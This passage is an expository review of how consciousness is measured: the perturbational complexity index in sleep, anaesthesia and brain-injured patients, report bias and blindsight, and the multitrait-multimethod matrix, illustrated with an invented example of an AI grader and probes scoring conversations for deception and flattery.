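A statistical test then determines whether each source is significantly active at each moment in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. The results form a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each moment, where one means active and zero means not. Random noise rarely passes the test, so it adds little to the matrix, whereas noise can easily inflate a measure of the complexity of ordinary EEG.

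The next step is to find out how far the matrix can be compressed, using the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the method behind zip files. The algorithm reads a sequence from left to right and cuts off a piece as soon as that piece differs from every earlier stretch of the sequence. The number of pieces is the complexity. Both of these strings have 16 digits, half of them ones:

| String | Pieces | Complexity |
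|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0 / 1 / 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0110100011101001 | 0 / 1 / 10 / 100 / 0111 / 01001 | 6 |

In the regular string, each digit after the first two repeats the digit two places earlier, so one piece covers the rest. In the irregular string, the third digit is a 1, which has occurred before, but "10" has not, so the algorithm ends the piece after "10". The next two digits are "10" again, so the algorithm extends the next piece to "100", which is new.

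A large matrix yields more pieces than a small one, and a matrix with a balanced mixture of ones and zeros usually yields more than one that is nearly all zeros. The index corrects for both:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

In this formula, c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the matrix, and H is the source entropy, which depends only on the proportion of ones. H is 1 when half the entries are ones and about 0.47 when a tenth are. A long random sequence scores close to 1. The two strings above would score 0.75 and 1.5, because the correction works properly only for sequences far longer than 16 digits.

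PCI can be low because activity stays local or because widespread activity is uniform. Casali and colleagues illustrate both cases with one volunteer, who scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief response that stayed near the coil. A stronger pulse produced a large response that spread across much of the cortex, but the areas responded in much the same way, so the matrix compressed well. The two sleeping scores were 0.21 and 0.23. A measure of how far activity spreads would have given the two responses very different scores.

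Researchers usually stimulate several places and keep the highest score. In healthy people the choice of place made no significant difference, but in an injured brain a pulse aimed at dead tissue produces no response, and a low score there can't be used to judge the rest of the cortex. Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to 0 when the source entropy is 0.08 or less, which corresponds to about one active entry in a hundred, because chance alone could produce that much activity.

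### Sleep, anaesthesia and the first patients

Casali and colleagues measured PCI in 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state (now often called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome) open their eyes but show only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients show some purposeful behaviour, though not consistently. Locked-in patients are fully conscious but can communicate only with their eyes.

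| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recently emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

The healthy volunteers' scores fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. Xenon, propofol and midazolam act on the brain in different ways, but all lowered PCI to about the level of deep sleep, which makes it less likely that the index merely detects a particular drug. Among the patients the gap almost disappears, with the highest score for a vegetative patient at 0.31 and the lowest for a minimally conscious patient at 0.32.

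Some of this success was to be expected, because the sleep and midazolam recordings, and those of 12 of the patients, came from earlier experiments. In those experiments, the same research groups had noticed that responses became either local or uniform when people lost consciousness, and they designed PCI to measure that difference. The xenon and propofol recordings were new, so they are the better test. The samples are also small. Even if 24 unconscious people all score low, the 95% interval for specificity (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) extends down to 86%. Casali and colleagues reasonably call the study "hypothesis-generating".

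### Why dreaming and ketamine matter

Nearly everyone in the 2013 study who was conscious could also respond, if only by moving their eyes, and none of the sleeping or deeply anaesthetised volunteers could. PCI might therefore have measured the ability to respond, which would make it useless for its main purpose of finding people who are conscious but cannot respond. The one conscious participant who could not respond was a volunteer measured during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, who scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. Casali and colleagues asked for more tests of this kind, during dreaming and under ketamine.

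Ketamine is an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive while they have vivid experiences. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, by Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, reanalyses an experiment in which 15 volunteers received xenon, propofol or ketamine, five per drug. Those given xenon or propofol remembered nothing afterwards. Those given ketamine all reported experiences, and their PCI stayed in the same range as when they were awake.

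| State | Responds at the time | Reports experience | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Yes | Yes, at once | High |
| Dreaming | No | Yes, after waking | High |
| Under ketamine | No | Yes, after waking | High |
| In deep sleep, no dream reported | No | No | Low |
| Under propofol, xenon or midazolam | No | No | Low |

The last four rows all describe people who do not respond, so responsiveness cannot explain why two rows have high scores and two have low ones. The scores do match whether people later report an experience. This is probably the best evidence for PCI, provided that people's reports on waking are trustworthy. It is still weak in places, since five high scores out of five under ketamine are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

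Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, built a benchmark from these cases. It consisted of 150people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate, who could confirm immediately or after waking whether they had been conscious. The researchers chose 0.31 as the cutoff that best separated the conscious from the unconscious recordings, and scores above it count as high. The cutoff produced no errors on the benchmark, but the researchers had chosen it using those same 150 people, so testing it on new people would be fairer.

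It may also have less room for error than the 2013 figures suggest. In a later study, *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, healthy, awake people scored as low as 0.32.

### Patients who cannot report

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 who were minimally conscious by bedside examination, 36 scored above it. If one accepts the examination as the standard, the sensitivity is 94.7%, with a 95% interval from 82% to 99%.

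Of the 43 vegetative patients, 13 had no measurable response to the pulse, 21 had a low score and 9 had a high one. Lack of oxygen was the main cause of injury among the 13. Their scores of 0 may not be measurements at all, because Casali and colleagues had warned that PCI is reliable only when the pulse produces a significant response. A 0 may mean that the cortex is too badly damaged to respond, or that the operator did not find the part that still could.

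The 9 high scorers are the reason for having such an index. Their behaviour was indistinguishable from that of people with no awareness, but their scores were in the range of people who are awake or dreaming. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that they may have kept "a capacity for consciousness that is not expressed in behavior". This careful wording changes the construct slightly, from consciousness to the capacity for it. A sleeper, for example, can have that capacity without being conscious at the moment, although the sleepers in the benchmark scored low.

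In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test on 24 new patients with the same equipment and cutoff. Neurologists examined each patient five times over two or three days and kept the best result. The two analysts who computed PCI did not know the diagnoses, but one of them was Casarotto, so the team was not entirely independent.

| Study | Patients | High PCI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
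| Casarotto and colleagues | 38 minimally conscious | 36 (95%) | 82–99% |
| Sinitsyn and colleagues | 12 minimally conscious | 11 (92%) | 62–99.8% |
| Casarotto and colleagues | 43 vegetative | 9 (21%) | 10–36% |
| Sinitsyn and colleagues | 11 vegetative | 4 (36%) | 11–69% |

The results of the two studies agree as closely as such small samples allow. The Moscow sensitivity is reassuring because the cutoff was fixed in advance, but alone it is also consistent with a test that misses a third of minimally conscious patients. The remaining patient had already emerged from the minimally conscious state and scored 0.52.

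The individual Moscow scores are more informative than the totals. The seven vegetative patients with low scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.26, and the four with high scores from 0.45 to 0.56. Moving the cutoff to 0.40 would not have changed the classification of any vegetative patient, so a little measurement noise does not explain the four high scores. These four patients did no better on the behavioural scale than the other seven. The minimally conscious patients were closer to the cutoff. One scored 0.33, and the one whom the test missed scored 0.27 after stimulation at a single site.

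Follow-up gives some support to the idea that a high score matters. In the 2016 study, 6 of the 8 high-scoring vegetative patients with known outcomes later became minimally conscious. In Moscow, 1 of 3 did, and the other two did not improve. With three patients, the 95% interval for the recovery rate runs from 1% to 91%, so this result is compatible with the 2016 one. Sinitsyn and colleagues also had no outcomes for their low-scoring vegetative patients, so we can't tell whether the high scorers did better. Even a strong link with recovery would not show that high-scoring patients were conscious when tested, because a cortex that can still produce complex responses may be more likely to recover either way.

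### Work in 2025 and 2026

Most patients in these studies had been injured months before. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of PCI on one critically ill patient soon after a brain injury. Other assessments had suggested a vegetative state, but the response to magnetic stimulation suggested that the patient might be conscious. Such early findings can influence decisions about a patient's care. The case shows that a team can do the test in intensive care, but not how often the test would be right there, because it involves only one patient, whose true state is unknown.

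Other researchers are looking for measures that don't need the magnetic pulse, which few hospitals can deliver and record properly. Breyton and colleagues simulated a brain of 84 connected regions and varied the strength of the connections. A simulated pulse produced its most complex response only within a narrow range of strengths. In that range, spontaneous activity also switched most freely between patterns, a property they call fluidity. They then calculated fluidity and three related measures from the resting EEGs of the 15 volunteers in the ketamine experiment. For every volunteer, at least one of the four measures separated wakefulness from anaesthesia perfectly. This standard is lenient, because a researcher with a new patient would not know which measure to trust. Fluidity worked for everyone given propofol or xenon, but the ketamine results were inconsistent, and one volunteer had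 higher fluidity under ketamine than awake.

*Thermodynamics of consciousness*, which studies another property of brain activity, also takes its PCI values from earlier work. New analyses of old recordings can show that other measures agree with PCI, but they don't test PCI on more people, and a quirk of the original recordings would carry over into every study that uses them.

New anchoring cases would help more. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a trial protocol, proposes to combine magnetic stimulation with dexmedetomidine, a sedative that Casali's study did not include. The only earlier human study of this combination found larger responses to stimulation at the front of the brain during sedation and no change further back. The effect on complexity is still unknown.

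### What nine high scores in 43 imply

It is tempting to read the 2016 result as showing that about a fifth of vegetative patients are conscious. That inference depends on how often PCI is high in a vegetative patient who is not conscious. Let c be the share of the patients who are conscious. High scores then come from the conscious patients whom the test detects and the unconscious patients whom it wrongly flags:

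share with high PCI = c × sensitivity + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity)

The share with high PCI was 9/43, or 0.209. If sensitivity is 0.947, as in the minimally conscious patients, then c = (0.209 + specificity − 1) / (0.947 + specificity − 1).

| Specificity in vegetative patients | Share conscious | Conscious patients among the 9 high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 13% | About 5 |
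| 0.79 | About 0% | None |

In the last row, specificity is 0.79, so false alarms would account for all 9 positive results, since 21% of 43 is about 9. The study would then have identified no conscious patients, even though that specificity would be respectable for many medical tests.

The other inputs are uncertain too. With perfect specificity, the interval of 10% to 36% for the share of patients with high scores implies that 11% to 38% are conscious. Leaving out the 13 patients who had no response raises the estimate from 22% to 32%. The sensitivity may also be wrong for this group, because it comes from patients well enough to show some purposeful behaviour. If PCI detects only 70% of conscious vegetative patients, the estimate rises from 22% to 30%.

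Specificity matters most, but the anchoring cases provide the least evidence about it. PCI made no false alarms on the benchmark, but the unconscious anchors were people asleep or anaesthetised who could wake up and report. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* suggests why this might matter. In low-scoring vegetative patients, as in deep sleep, cortical neurons briefly fall silent after the pulse, which cuts off the chain of responses. Complexity stopped growing after about 197 milliseconds on average, compared with 272 in healthy, awake people. It stopped growing earlier when the silence came earlier.

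Borsboom's account of validity calls for this kind of causal explanation, but this one is incomplete. It explains how a state of the cortex lowers the score, but not whether every unconscious brain is in that state. If an injury can remove consciousness while large parts of the cortex still respond normally, PCI will wrongly be high in a patient with that injury.

Taking the highest of several scores could also produce false alarms. If each stimulation site had an independent 6% chance of a false high score, four sites would give a 22% chance of at least one, enough to explain all nine patients. Errors at sites in the same brain are probably not independent, so the real effect should be smaller. Taking the highest score also can't explain all the high scores in Moscow, where two of the four high-scoring vegetative patients received stimulation at only one site.

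The Moscow scores were well above the cutoff, so careless measurement is an unlikely explanation. The dispute is more about whether a damaged cortex can respond in a complex way when the patient is unconscious. Sinitsyn and colleagues think it simpler to assume that it cannot, since high scores have so far always gone with consciousness. This is a reasonable working assumption at the bedside, where overlooking a conscious patient would be a terrible mistake. But using it to estimate specificity is circular, because the evidence comes only from people whose consciousness somebody could check.

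Better anchors exist for estimating sensitivity. Casali and colleagues proposed testing PCI on patients who seem vegetative but whose brain activity changes consistently when someone gives them instructions. High scores in those patients would support the sensitivity figure in the group where it is needed. *Measures of metabolism and complexity in the brain* recommends measuring the brain's metabolism alongside PCI, which would at least show whether high scorers also stand out on a different kind of test. To estimate specificity directly, however, researchers would need vegetative patients they knew were unconscious. A patient who doesn't follow instructions may be conscious but deaf or unable to understand speech, and one who recovers with no memory of the period may still have been conscious during it.

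## Whether people's reports can serve as the standard

Almost every measure of consciousness depends at some point on what people say about their own experience. The benchmark for PCI, for instance, counts sleepers as conscious if they describe a dream on waking. Vision experiments depend on reports even more directly. Researchers show someone a faint image hundreds of times, ask each time whether the person saw it, and sort the brain recordings by the answers. They treat activity on "seen" trials as conscious processing and activity on "unseen" trials as unconscious processing. Any systematic error in the reports carries over into these measures, and it is not obvious what researchers could check the reports against.

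### The response criterion

A person who gets a faint impression of a light has to decide whether that counts as seeing it. Signal detection theory models this decision. Each trial produces an internal signal whose strength varies at random. Signals are stronger on average when there is a light, but the ranges with and without a light overlap, so a fairly strong signal sometimes occurs with no light. The person therefore needs a threshold, called the response criterion, and answers "seen" whenever the signal exceeds it. The same signal can lead to either answer, depending on where the threshold is.

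The theory describes each observer with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signal with a light and the average without one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c is conservative, meaning the person needs a strong signal to say "seen", and a negative c is liberal. With a d′ of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint, a person says "seen" on 84% of trials with a light and 16% of trials without one. If the threshold rises by 0.7 standard deviations, these figures fall to 62% and 4%. The person can distinguish light from no light as well as before, but says "seen" less often.

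Penalties for errors, instructions and the frequency of the stimulus can all move the threshold for reporting a stimulus as seen. The Perceptual Awareness Scale is meant to address this by offering more choices than "seen" and "unseen". The philosopher Michel recounts in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* that the scale's developers asked participants to devise their own categories for rating their experience of simple shapes. Almost everyone arrived at four: "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". Many researchers now treat the lowest rating as a sign that the person experienced nothing.

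### Moving the criterion with penalties

Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, examined how moving the threshold affects measures of brain activity. They first simulated 10,000 trials and sorted them into "seen" and "unseen" using a liberal or a conservative threshold. The conservative threshold raised the average signal in both groups, rather than simply giving a purer sample of conscious trials.

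For example, suppose signals on trials with a stimulus have an average strength of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Average signal, "seen" trials | Average signal, "unseen" trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (liberal) | 2.51 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 (conservative) | 3.14 | 1.49 |

Signals between 1.5 and 2.5 are the weakest of the "seen" trials under the liberal threshold and the strongest of the "unseen" trials under the conservative one. Moving them from "seen" to "unseen" raises the average signal in both groups, although the signals themselves don't change.

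Fahrenfort and colleagues then looked for this effect in two EEG experiments. Participants watched a rapid stream of line patterns, and on three-quarters of trials one of the patterns contained a square made of lines at right angles to the background. In the first experiment, 16 people pressed a button whenever they saw a square, which appeared for 40 milliseconds. In some blocks they heard an unpleasant tone after each miss and were told that it cost them €0.03 of a bonus. In the others, the tone followed each false alarm, at a supposed cost of €0.10. (Everyone received the full bonus in the end, as the ethics committee required.)

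The second experiment used the Perceptual Awareness Scale and squares shown for 30 milliseconds, with usable data from 26 people. A rating of 0 counted as a miss if a square had appeared, and a rating of 1, 2 or 3 counted as a false alarm if none had. Each penalised error cost €0.01. Participants were told to keep rating what they actually experienced, whatever the feedback.

The last two columns below show how often an observer with the average criterion and sensitivity would report a square.

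| Response and penalty | Criterion | Sensitivity | "Seen", square present | "Seen", no square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, misses penalised | −0.30 | 2.12 | 91% | 22% |
| Button, false alarms penalised | 0.73 | 2.39 | 68% | 3% |
| Scale, misses penalised | −0.59 | 1.29 | 89% | 48% |
| Scale, false alarms penalised | 0.60 | 1.59 | 58% | 8% |

The penalties shifted the criterion a lot but changed sensitivity only slightly. Using the scale did not prevent this shift. When misses were penalised, people using the scale reported at least a brief glimpse on almost half of the trials that had no square.

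Fahrenfort and colleagues measured the brain's response by training classifiers to tell from the EEG whether a trial contained a square, then testing them on people whose data they had not used in training. When they sorted the trials by report, classification was better under the conservative criterion at 266 and 430 milliseconds after the square appeared, but not at 137. The criterion made no reliable difference when they left the trials unsorted. The difference therefore came from the sorting, and not from the penalties making the brain's response to the square generally stronger.

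This matters most for claims about unconscious perception. If a classifier can detect the square from brain activity on "unseen" trials, a researcher may conclude that the brain processed it unconsciously. In the first experiment, the strength of that evidence depended on which kind of error cost money.

The simulation had predicted an increase in both groups, but the effect was significant only for "unseen" trials in the first experiment and appeared mostly in the "seen" ratings in the second. Fahrenfort and colleagues later found in their simulation that high sensitivity makes the effect larger in "unseen" trials and low sensitivity makes it larger in "seen" trials, which fits the two experiments. This explanation is plausible, but they worked it out after seeing the results, and the experiments also differed in how people responded. If it is right, researchers cannot easily correct for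 the criterion, because the size of the distortion in each group depends on the details of the task.

### How much the penalties prove

In *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) objected to almost everything in the original paper except its data. Overgaard, who had helped to develop the scale, and Sandberg pointed out that they had already modelled how estimates of processing below the reported threshold grow as the criterion becomes more conservative, and had never claimed the scale was immune to shifts in the criterion. They also criticised one of the instructions, "Only press 0 if you are 100% convinced that no square appeared". Participants who follow it report how confident they are, which may not be the same as what they experience.

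They objected mainly to the penalties, arguing that punishment can disrupt almost any psychological test. If experimenters punished one group for extraverted answers on a personality test and another for introverted ones, the groups would appear to have very different personalities, but this would show only that punishment changes people's answers. In their view, most researchers need only acknowledge the limits of reports. A study that compares clearer with less clear experiences can still show that brain activity differs between them, even if the criterion affects the size of the difference.

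In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025), Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues replied that the earlier modelling contained no brain data and had not shown the effect on conscious and unconscious measures together. They said that their feedback had been truthful and that similar shifts occur without punishment when stimuli become more or less frequent. They also argued that acknowledging a confound does not remove it, especially when other researchers take a rating of "no experience" literally and base claims about unconscious memory on it.

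Fahrenfort and colleagues called their own experiment "a caricature of actual experimental practice", and it doesn't show how much the criterion shifts in an ordinary study. But frequencies and instructions also vary between ordinary studies, so the problem is not confined to experiments with fines.

The argument assumes that the penalties changed people's reports but not their experience. In a survey of consciousness researchers, about two in three thought that a penalty for misses would not make someone experience a light more often, while one in four thought it definitely would. Signal detection theory cannot settle this, because the criterion, c, shifts in the same way whether the person's experience changes or only their answers.

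*The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 505 people that tried to separate the two possibilities. On some trials, participants said whether a faint striped patch had been present. On others, they turned a mouse wheel until a second patch matched the contrast of the one they had seen. The researchers made patches more frequent, penalized misses more than false alarms, or drew attention to the patch's location with a small circle. All three changes led people to say "present" more often. According to the researchers' model, only the circle changed the contrast people chose when they made the second patch visible. The other two changes affected how often people set the contrast to zero, as if they had first decided "present" or "absent" and then matched the contrast.

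When the researchers removed the present-or-absent question from the experiment, frequency no longer influenced the matches. This is good evidence that frequency had affected the decision and not the experience, at least for simple patches. But matching is also a kind of report. It avoids one known bias, but anyone who doubts that people can judge their own experience will have the same doubt about the matches they make with a mouse wheel.

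### Blindsight

Blindsight is the hardest case for using reports as the standard. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet identify objects there better than chance when experimenters make them guess. Many researchers regard this as unconscious vision. Others think these patients have faint, degraded vision and a very conservative criterion for reporting it.

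*Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, a study that raises the same issue in healthy people, follows the usual procedure of contrasting a forced choice with a yes-or-no question about awareness. An observer's threshold for saying "seen" affects only the yes-or-no answers. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 1 and a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average signal without a stimulus. The observer will say "seen" on only 7% of trials with a stimulus. But if the task is to pick which of two moments contained the stimulus, the observer can choose the stronger signal and be right 76% of the time. The result looks like blindsight, but the calculation doesn't show whether the observer had a faint experience on the other 93% of trials.

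The wording of the question also affects the results. According to the review *The nature of blindsight*, some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked about "seeing" it. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) describes tests of a patient whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, and the results again differed depending on the measure.

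Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (*Seeing without Seeing?*, 2008) studied GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right of her visual field after a haemorrhage. When they showed her triangles, circles and squares in the blind area, she answered "not seen" 26 times out of 33 but still named 12 of those 26 shapes correctly. Her yes-or-no answers did not reliably predict her accuracy. When she instead rated how clearly she saw each shape on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, higher ratings went with more correct answers, as they did in her healthy field. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that she had degraded conscious vision in the blind area and had set too high a threshold for answering yes.

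There are too few trials to support a strong conclusion. Someone guessing among three shapes would get at least 12 of 26 right about one time in eight. GR correctly named 6 of the 7 shapes she reported seeing, so her yes-or-no answers may have tracked her accuracy to some extent too. Because the penalties moved ratings at every level of the scale, we can't use the scale to determine where GR's threshold should have been.

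### Can anyone show that a report is wrong?

The philosopher Irvine (2012) argued in *Old problems with new measures in the science of consciousness* that a better procedure would not solve this problem. If introspection is the only way to investigate experience, researchers have nothing to compare a report with, and "even extreme biases cannot be discounted as bad". They can establish that GR's yes-or-no threshold was higher than someone else's, but calling it too high assumes that they know what she experienced.

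In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel calls this the arbitrariness argument and offers two answers. The first, concordance-calibration, compares procedures that rely on different assumptions. If they agree across many cases, the most likely explanation is that they detect the same thing. None has to be accurate at the start, as early checks of thermometers against touch show. If a person moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but it cannot be both. Thermometers avoided such contradictions, which gave people a reason to prefer them to touch.

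For consciousness, Michel compares reports with performance, such as how well someone detects or identifies a stimulus. Performance is some evidence of consciousness because people who see a thing better are more likely to be conscious of it. For example, if a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen every few seconds, pressing a button each time it appears is good evidence of consciously seeing it. Reports are also some evidence because people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. A report procedure that agrees with performance in easy cases, and with what people say about themselves in cases like blindsight, is therefore better than performance alone.

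This is a good answer to the claim that a comparison needs a perfect standard. It is less convincing about blindsight, where the two principles conflict. If GR identifies shapes well, her performance suggests that she sees them consciously, while her reports suggest that she does not. Michel trusts the reports more, but someone who trusted performance more could use the same reasoning to conclude that blindsight patients are wrong about whether they see consciously.

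Michel's other method, model-calibration, needs no second procedure. Researchers model how a procedure would behave with and without a suspected bias, then see which model fits the data. In Michel's example, Fleming and Dolan asked people to decide whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word and then bet £5 or 50p on their answer. Some researchers use such bets as a sign of consciousness. People who particularly dislike losing money should bet low more often, whatever they saw, especially when the stakes are high. The bets fitted the model that included this bias, and other researchers later designed wagers without losses.

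Critics reply that introspection is too complicated to model. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls it "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti." Michel answers that researchers only have to model systematic errors, since accidental button presses and other random errors largely cancel out over many trials. A procedure also has to be only accurate enough for its purpose. For instance, researchers can still compare two groups in an experiment if the same bias affects both.

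Fahrenfort and colleagues used model-calibration fairly successfully. They modelled a bias, predicted its effect and found something close to it. In blindsight, however, a model can show that GR answers as if her threshold were high, but not how strong a signal has to be before she experiences anything, because the same threshold fits a patient who ignores faint experiences and one who has none. A constant bias cancels out in comparisons, but that doesn't help here, because the question is whether this one patient saw anything at all.

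### Looking for a common mechanism

McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel that researchers can detect errors in reports but thinks Michel's argument leaves two worries unanswered. One is that people may trust performance as a sign of consciousness because they notice, in their own case, that seeing well and seeing consciously go together. That trust would then rest on introspection, and it is unclear how performance could overrule the kind of report it relies on. The bucket example doesn't help, because it involves one sensation contradicting another, whereas blindsight patients consistently deny seeing the stimuli.

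The other worry is that Michel's principles conflict. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, one should stay neutral until there is further evidence. McKilliam accepts that some cases are clear. People with Anton syndrome are blind after brain damage but insist that they can see, and nobody believes them. Blindsight is not as clear, and researchers tend to settle it according to the theory they already favour.

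McKilliam's remedy is the natural kind method. Researchers start with reports as an imperfect guide and look for behaviour and brain processes that accompany them so regularly that a common mechanism is the best explanation. They then use evidence of that mechanism to judge disputed reports. Although they relied on introspection to find this evidence, they can use it to reject an introspective report if doing so best explains all the data, just as they can use a reliable thermometer to show that two buckets are equally warm when one feels colder.

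McKilliam illustrates the method with mental imagery. Most people say that imagining something is a little like seeing it, but some say they have no such experience. In several studies, imagining a coloured pattern barely affected which of two competing patterns these people saw next, frightening stories affected the electrical conductance of their skin less than other people's, and their pupils did not respond to the brightness of imagined objects. If someone claims vivid imagery but shows none of the usual effects, and researchers can find no fault in the tests, the best explanation may be that the person is mistaken, which goes further than Irvine's argument allows.

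In the opposite case, which is closer to blindsight, someone might deny having imagery but show all the physical effects. Either the person is wrong or the imagery is unconscious. McKilliam suggests looking for a separate group of people with unconscious imagery, who should differ from everyone else in their thinking and brain activity. If a thorough search finds no such group, the person is probably mistaken.

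Applying this to blindsight is harder than McKilliam's optimism suggests. Patients with blindsight have lost part of the visual cortex, so their brains will differ from healthy ones whether their remaining vision is unconscious or conscious but faint. Researchers would need to know which differences matter for experience, and theories of consciousness disagree about that. Researchers could compare trials that healthy people report as "seen" and "unseen", but the results would depend partly on where those people had set their criterion for reporting "seen".

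## Agreement and disagreement between measures

In Michel's concordance-calibration, researchers take agreement between different procedures as a sign that they detect the same thing. But procedures can also agree because they share a flaw. If two AI graders both mark down long answers, their scores will agree to some extent whatever the answers are about. Agreement is therefore weak evidence until researchers know what causes it. Psychologists have had a method for finding the cause since 1959.

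### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a construct and a method. An anxiety questionnaire reflects both anxiety and how people answer questionnaires, such as a habit of agreeing with every statement. A single test cannot separate the two, so the paper recommends measuring several constructs, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

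Agreement between different measures of the same construct is convergent evidence. Weak agreement between a measure and measures of other constructs is discriminant evidence. A method effect is agreement that comes from a shared format or procedure rather than from the construct.

Suppose researchers score 500 chatbot conversations for deception and for flattery of the user. An AI grader reads each transcript and rates it for both. Two probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to measure a property, give two more scores. The figures below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two runs of the same measure.

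| | Deception, grader | Flattery, grader | Deception, probe | Flattery, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, grader | (0.85) | | | |
| Flattery, grader | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Deception, probe | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Flattery, probe | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

Measures of the same construct by different methods correlate at 0.35. Campbell and Fiske require this correlation to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlation between measures that share neither construct nor method, which is 0.20. It should also be higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method, but that is 0.70 here. The constructs should also relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the table, but checking this takes at least three constructs.

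The deception probe's agreement with the grader's deception rating is well below 0.70, and the grader's flattery rating predicts its deception rating much better than the probe does. Perhaps the grader gives unpleasant conversations low marks for everything, while both probes react to the topic.

If the grader and the probes have nothing in common except the constructs, the construct accounts for 0.35 of the variance in each score. The two constructs must then correlate at 0.20/0.35 = 0.57. They explain 0.20 of the 0.70 correlation between scores from the same method, so the method accounts for the other 0.50, which is more than the construct does. The remaining 0.15 of the variance is random error. This calculation is a small example of a latent factor model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as the simplest mathematical model of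 convergent and discriminant evidence.

The two methods may well have more in common than that. If a developer trained the probes on the grader's labels, for example, the grader's biases would raise every correlation between them. Campbell and Fiske therefore put more weight on the gap between 0.35 and 0.20, which suggests that the two methods detect something specific to each construct even if they share a bias.

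Two measures of the same trait can correlate less than measures of different traits that share a method. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study that assessed schoolchildren with peer ratings and a word-association test. The peer ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated 0.63 to 0.78 with one another, but each correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the word-association measure of the same trait.

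### How unreliability lowers a correlation

Random error also makes measures disagree. The usual formula, from the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The word-association test in the 1934 study was very unreliable. Its courtesy scores had a reliability of 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the children's ratings. Since √(0.28 × 0.82) is 0.48, even perfect agreement about courtesy would have produced a correlation of only 0.48. Dividing the observed 0.13 by 0.48 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.27. The corrected correlations for the other three traits are between 0.18 and 0.28.

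Noise therefore explains part of the disagreement but not most of it. The same correction raises the correlation between rated courtesy and rated honesty from 0.74 to 0.91, so the children hardly distinguished the two. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* reaches a similar conclusion about noise in laboratory tasks that score people on both speed and errors. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.66 would raise a correlation from about 0.3 to about 0.5, which is still low for two scores from the same task.

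The correction for attenuation depends on accurate reliability estimates. With estimated reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, it turns an observed correlation of 0.5 into 1.12, which is impossible. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, prefer to measure each construct with several indicators and fit a model that separates out the error before comparing the correlations.

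### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

AI researchers have rarely measured every construct by every method. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) arranges nine existing metrics for language models by trait and method, but pairs each method with only one trait. Detecting a method effect requires using one method on at least two traits, so this layout cannot reveal one.

Desai and colleagues also lacked a complete matrix, but they had enough benchmarks to make similar comparisons. Of their 56 benchmarks, 17 covered four capabilities and 39 covered seven safety concepts. They took a short description of each benchmark's purpose from the paper that introduced it, then grouped similar descriptions under one concept. Where HELM, an earlier benchmark project, had already assigned a category, they used that. Some of the groups are very broad. "Unsafe behavior", for instance, includes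 a test of knowledge useful for making weapons and a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and agreement between those two would be surprising.

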